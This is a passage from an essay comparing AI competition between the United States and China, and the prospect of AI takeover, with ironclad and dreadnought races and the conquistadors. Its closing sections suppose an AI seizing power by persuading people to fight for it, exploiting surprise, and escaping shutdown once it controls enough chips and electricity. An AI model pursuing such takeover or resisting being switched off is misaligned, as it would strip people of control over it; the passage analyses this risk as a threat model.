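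Epoch had earlier estimated that the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. At that pace, the five points between the October leaders and the new record represent four months of progress, or two months at twice that pace. However, released models' scores may not show the real gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when its unreleased models are included.

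China is further behind. On a cybersecurity version of the index, Mantell and Stewart put the best model with freely downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts chip exports and American companies try to stop Chinese companies from training on the output of American models.

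China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Both descriptions could be right, since 3 per cent of 169 points is about five points, or several months of progress. The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

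China's lag in AI of six to nine months is shorter than the fourteen months between *Gloire* and *Warrior* or the nearly three years between *Dreadnought* and *Nassau*. Even if AI progress were twice as fast as normal, that lag would equal only twelve to eighteen months of progress at the normal speed.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The comparison between AI and the conquistadors is strongest on politics. An AI would not need an army of robots if it could persuade people to fight for it. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. Cortés similarly used Tlaxcala, and his allies did not expect the direct Spanish rule that followed.

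Surprise could also matter as much as it did at Cajamarca. An AI could study a lot of human history and politics, while people have no experience of an AI trying to seize power. But people have at least discussed the danger already, whereas Atahualpa had probably never heard of Moctezuma.

The analogy is much weaker for competition between states. The Aztecs could not make steel or breed horses in time, but China and the United States both build advanced AI. Their race looks more like the ironclad and dreadnought races, in which the leader's rival had similar ships within a few years.

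AI also differs from warships in ways that could make a lead shorter or more useful. A spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would have the finished model and need only computers to run it, whereas one who stole *Dreadnought*'s plans still needed a shipyard, guns and a trained crew. But the leader could run thousands of copies of a new model at once, while a navy needed years to build and man a second squadron.

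An AI acting alone would need chips and electricity, and until it controlled enough of both, the people it was trying to overthrow could switch it off. Cortés did not have this weakness, because his men could live off the country and reach safety in Tlaxcala after a defeat.
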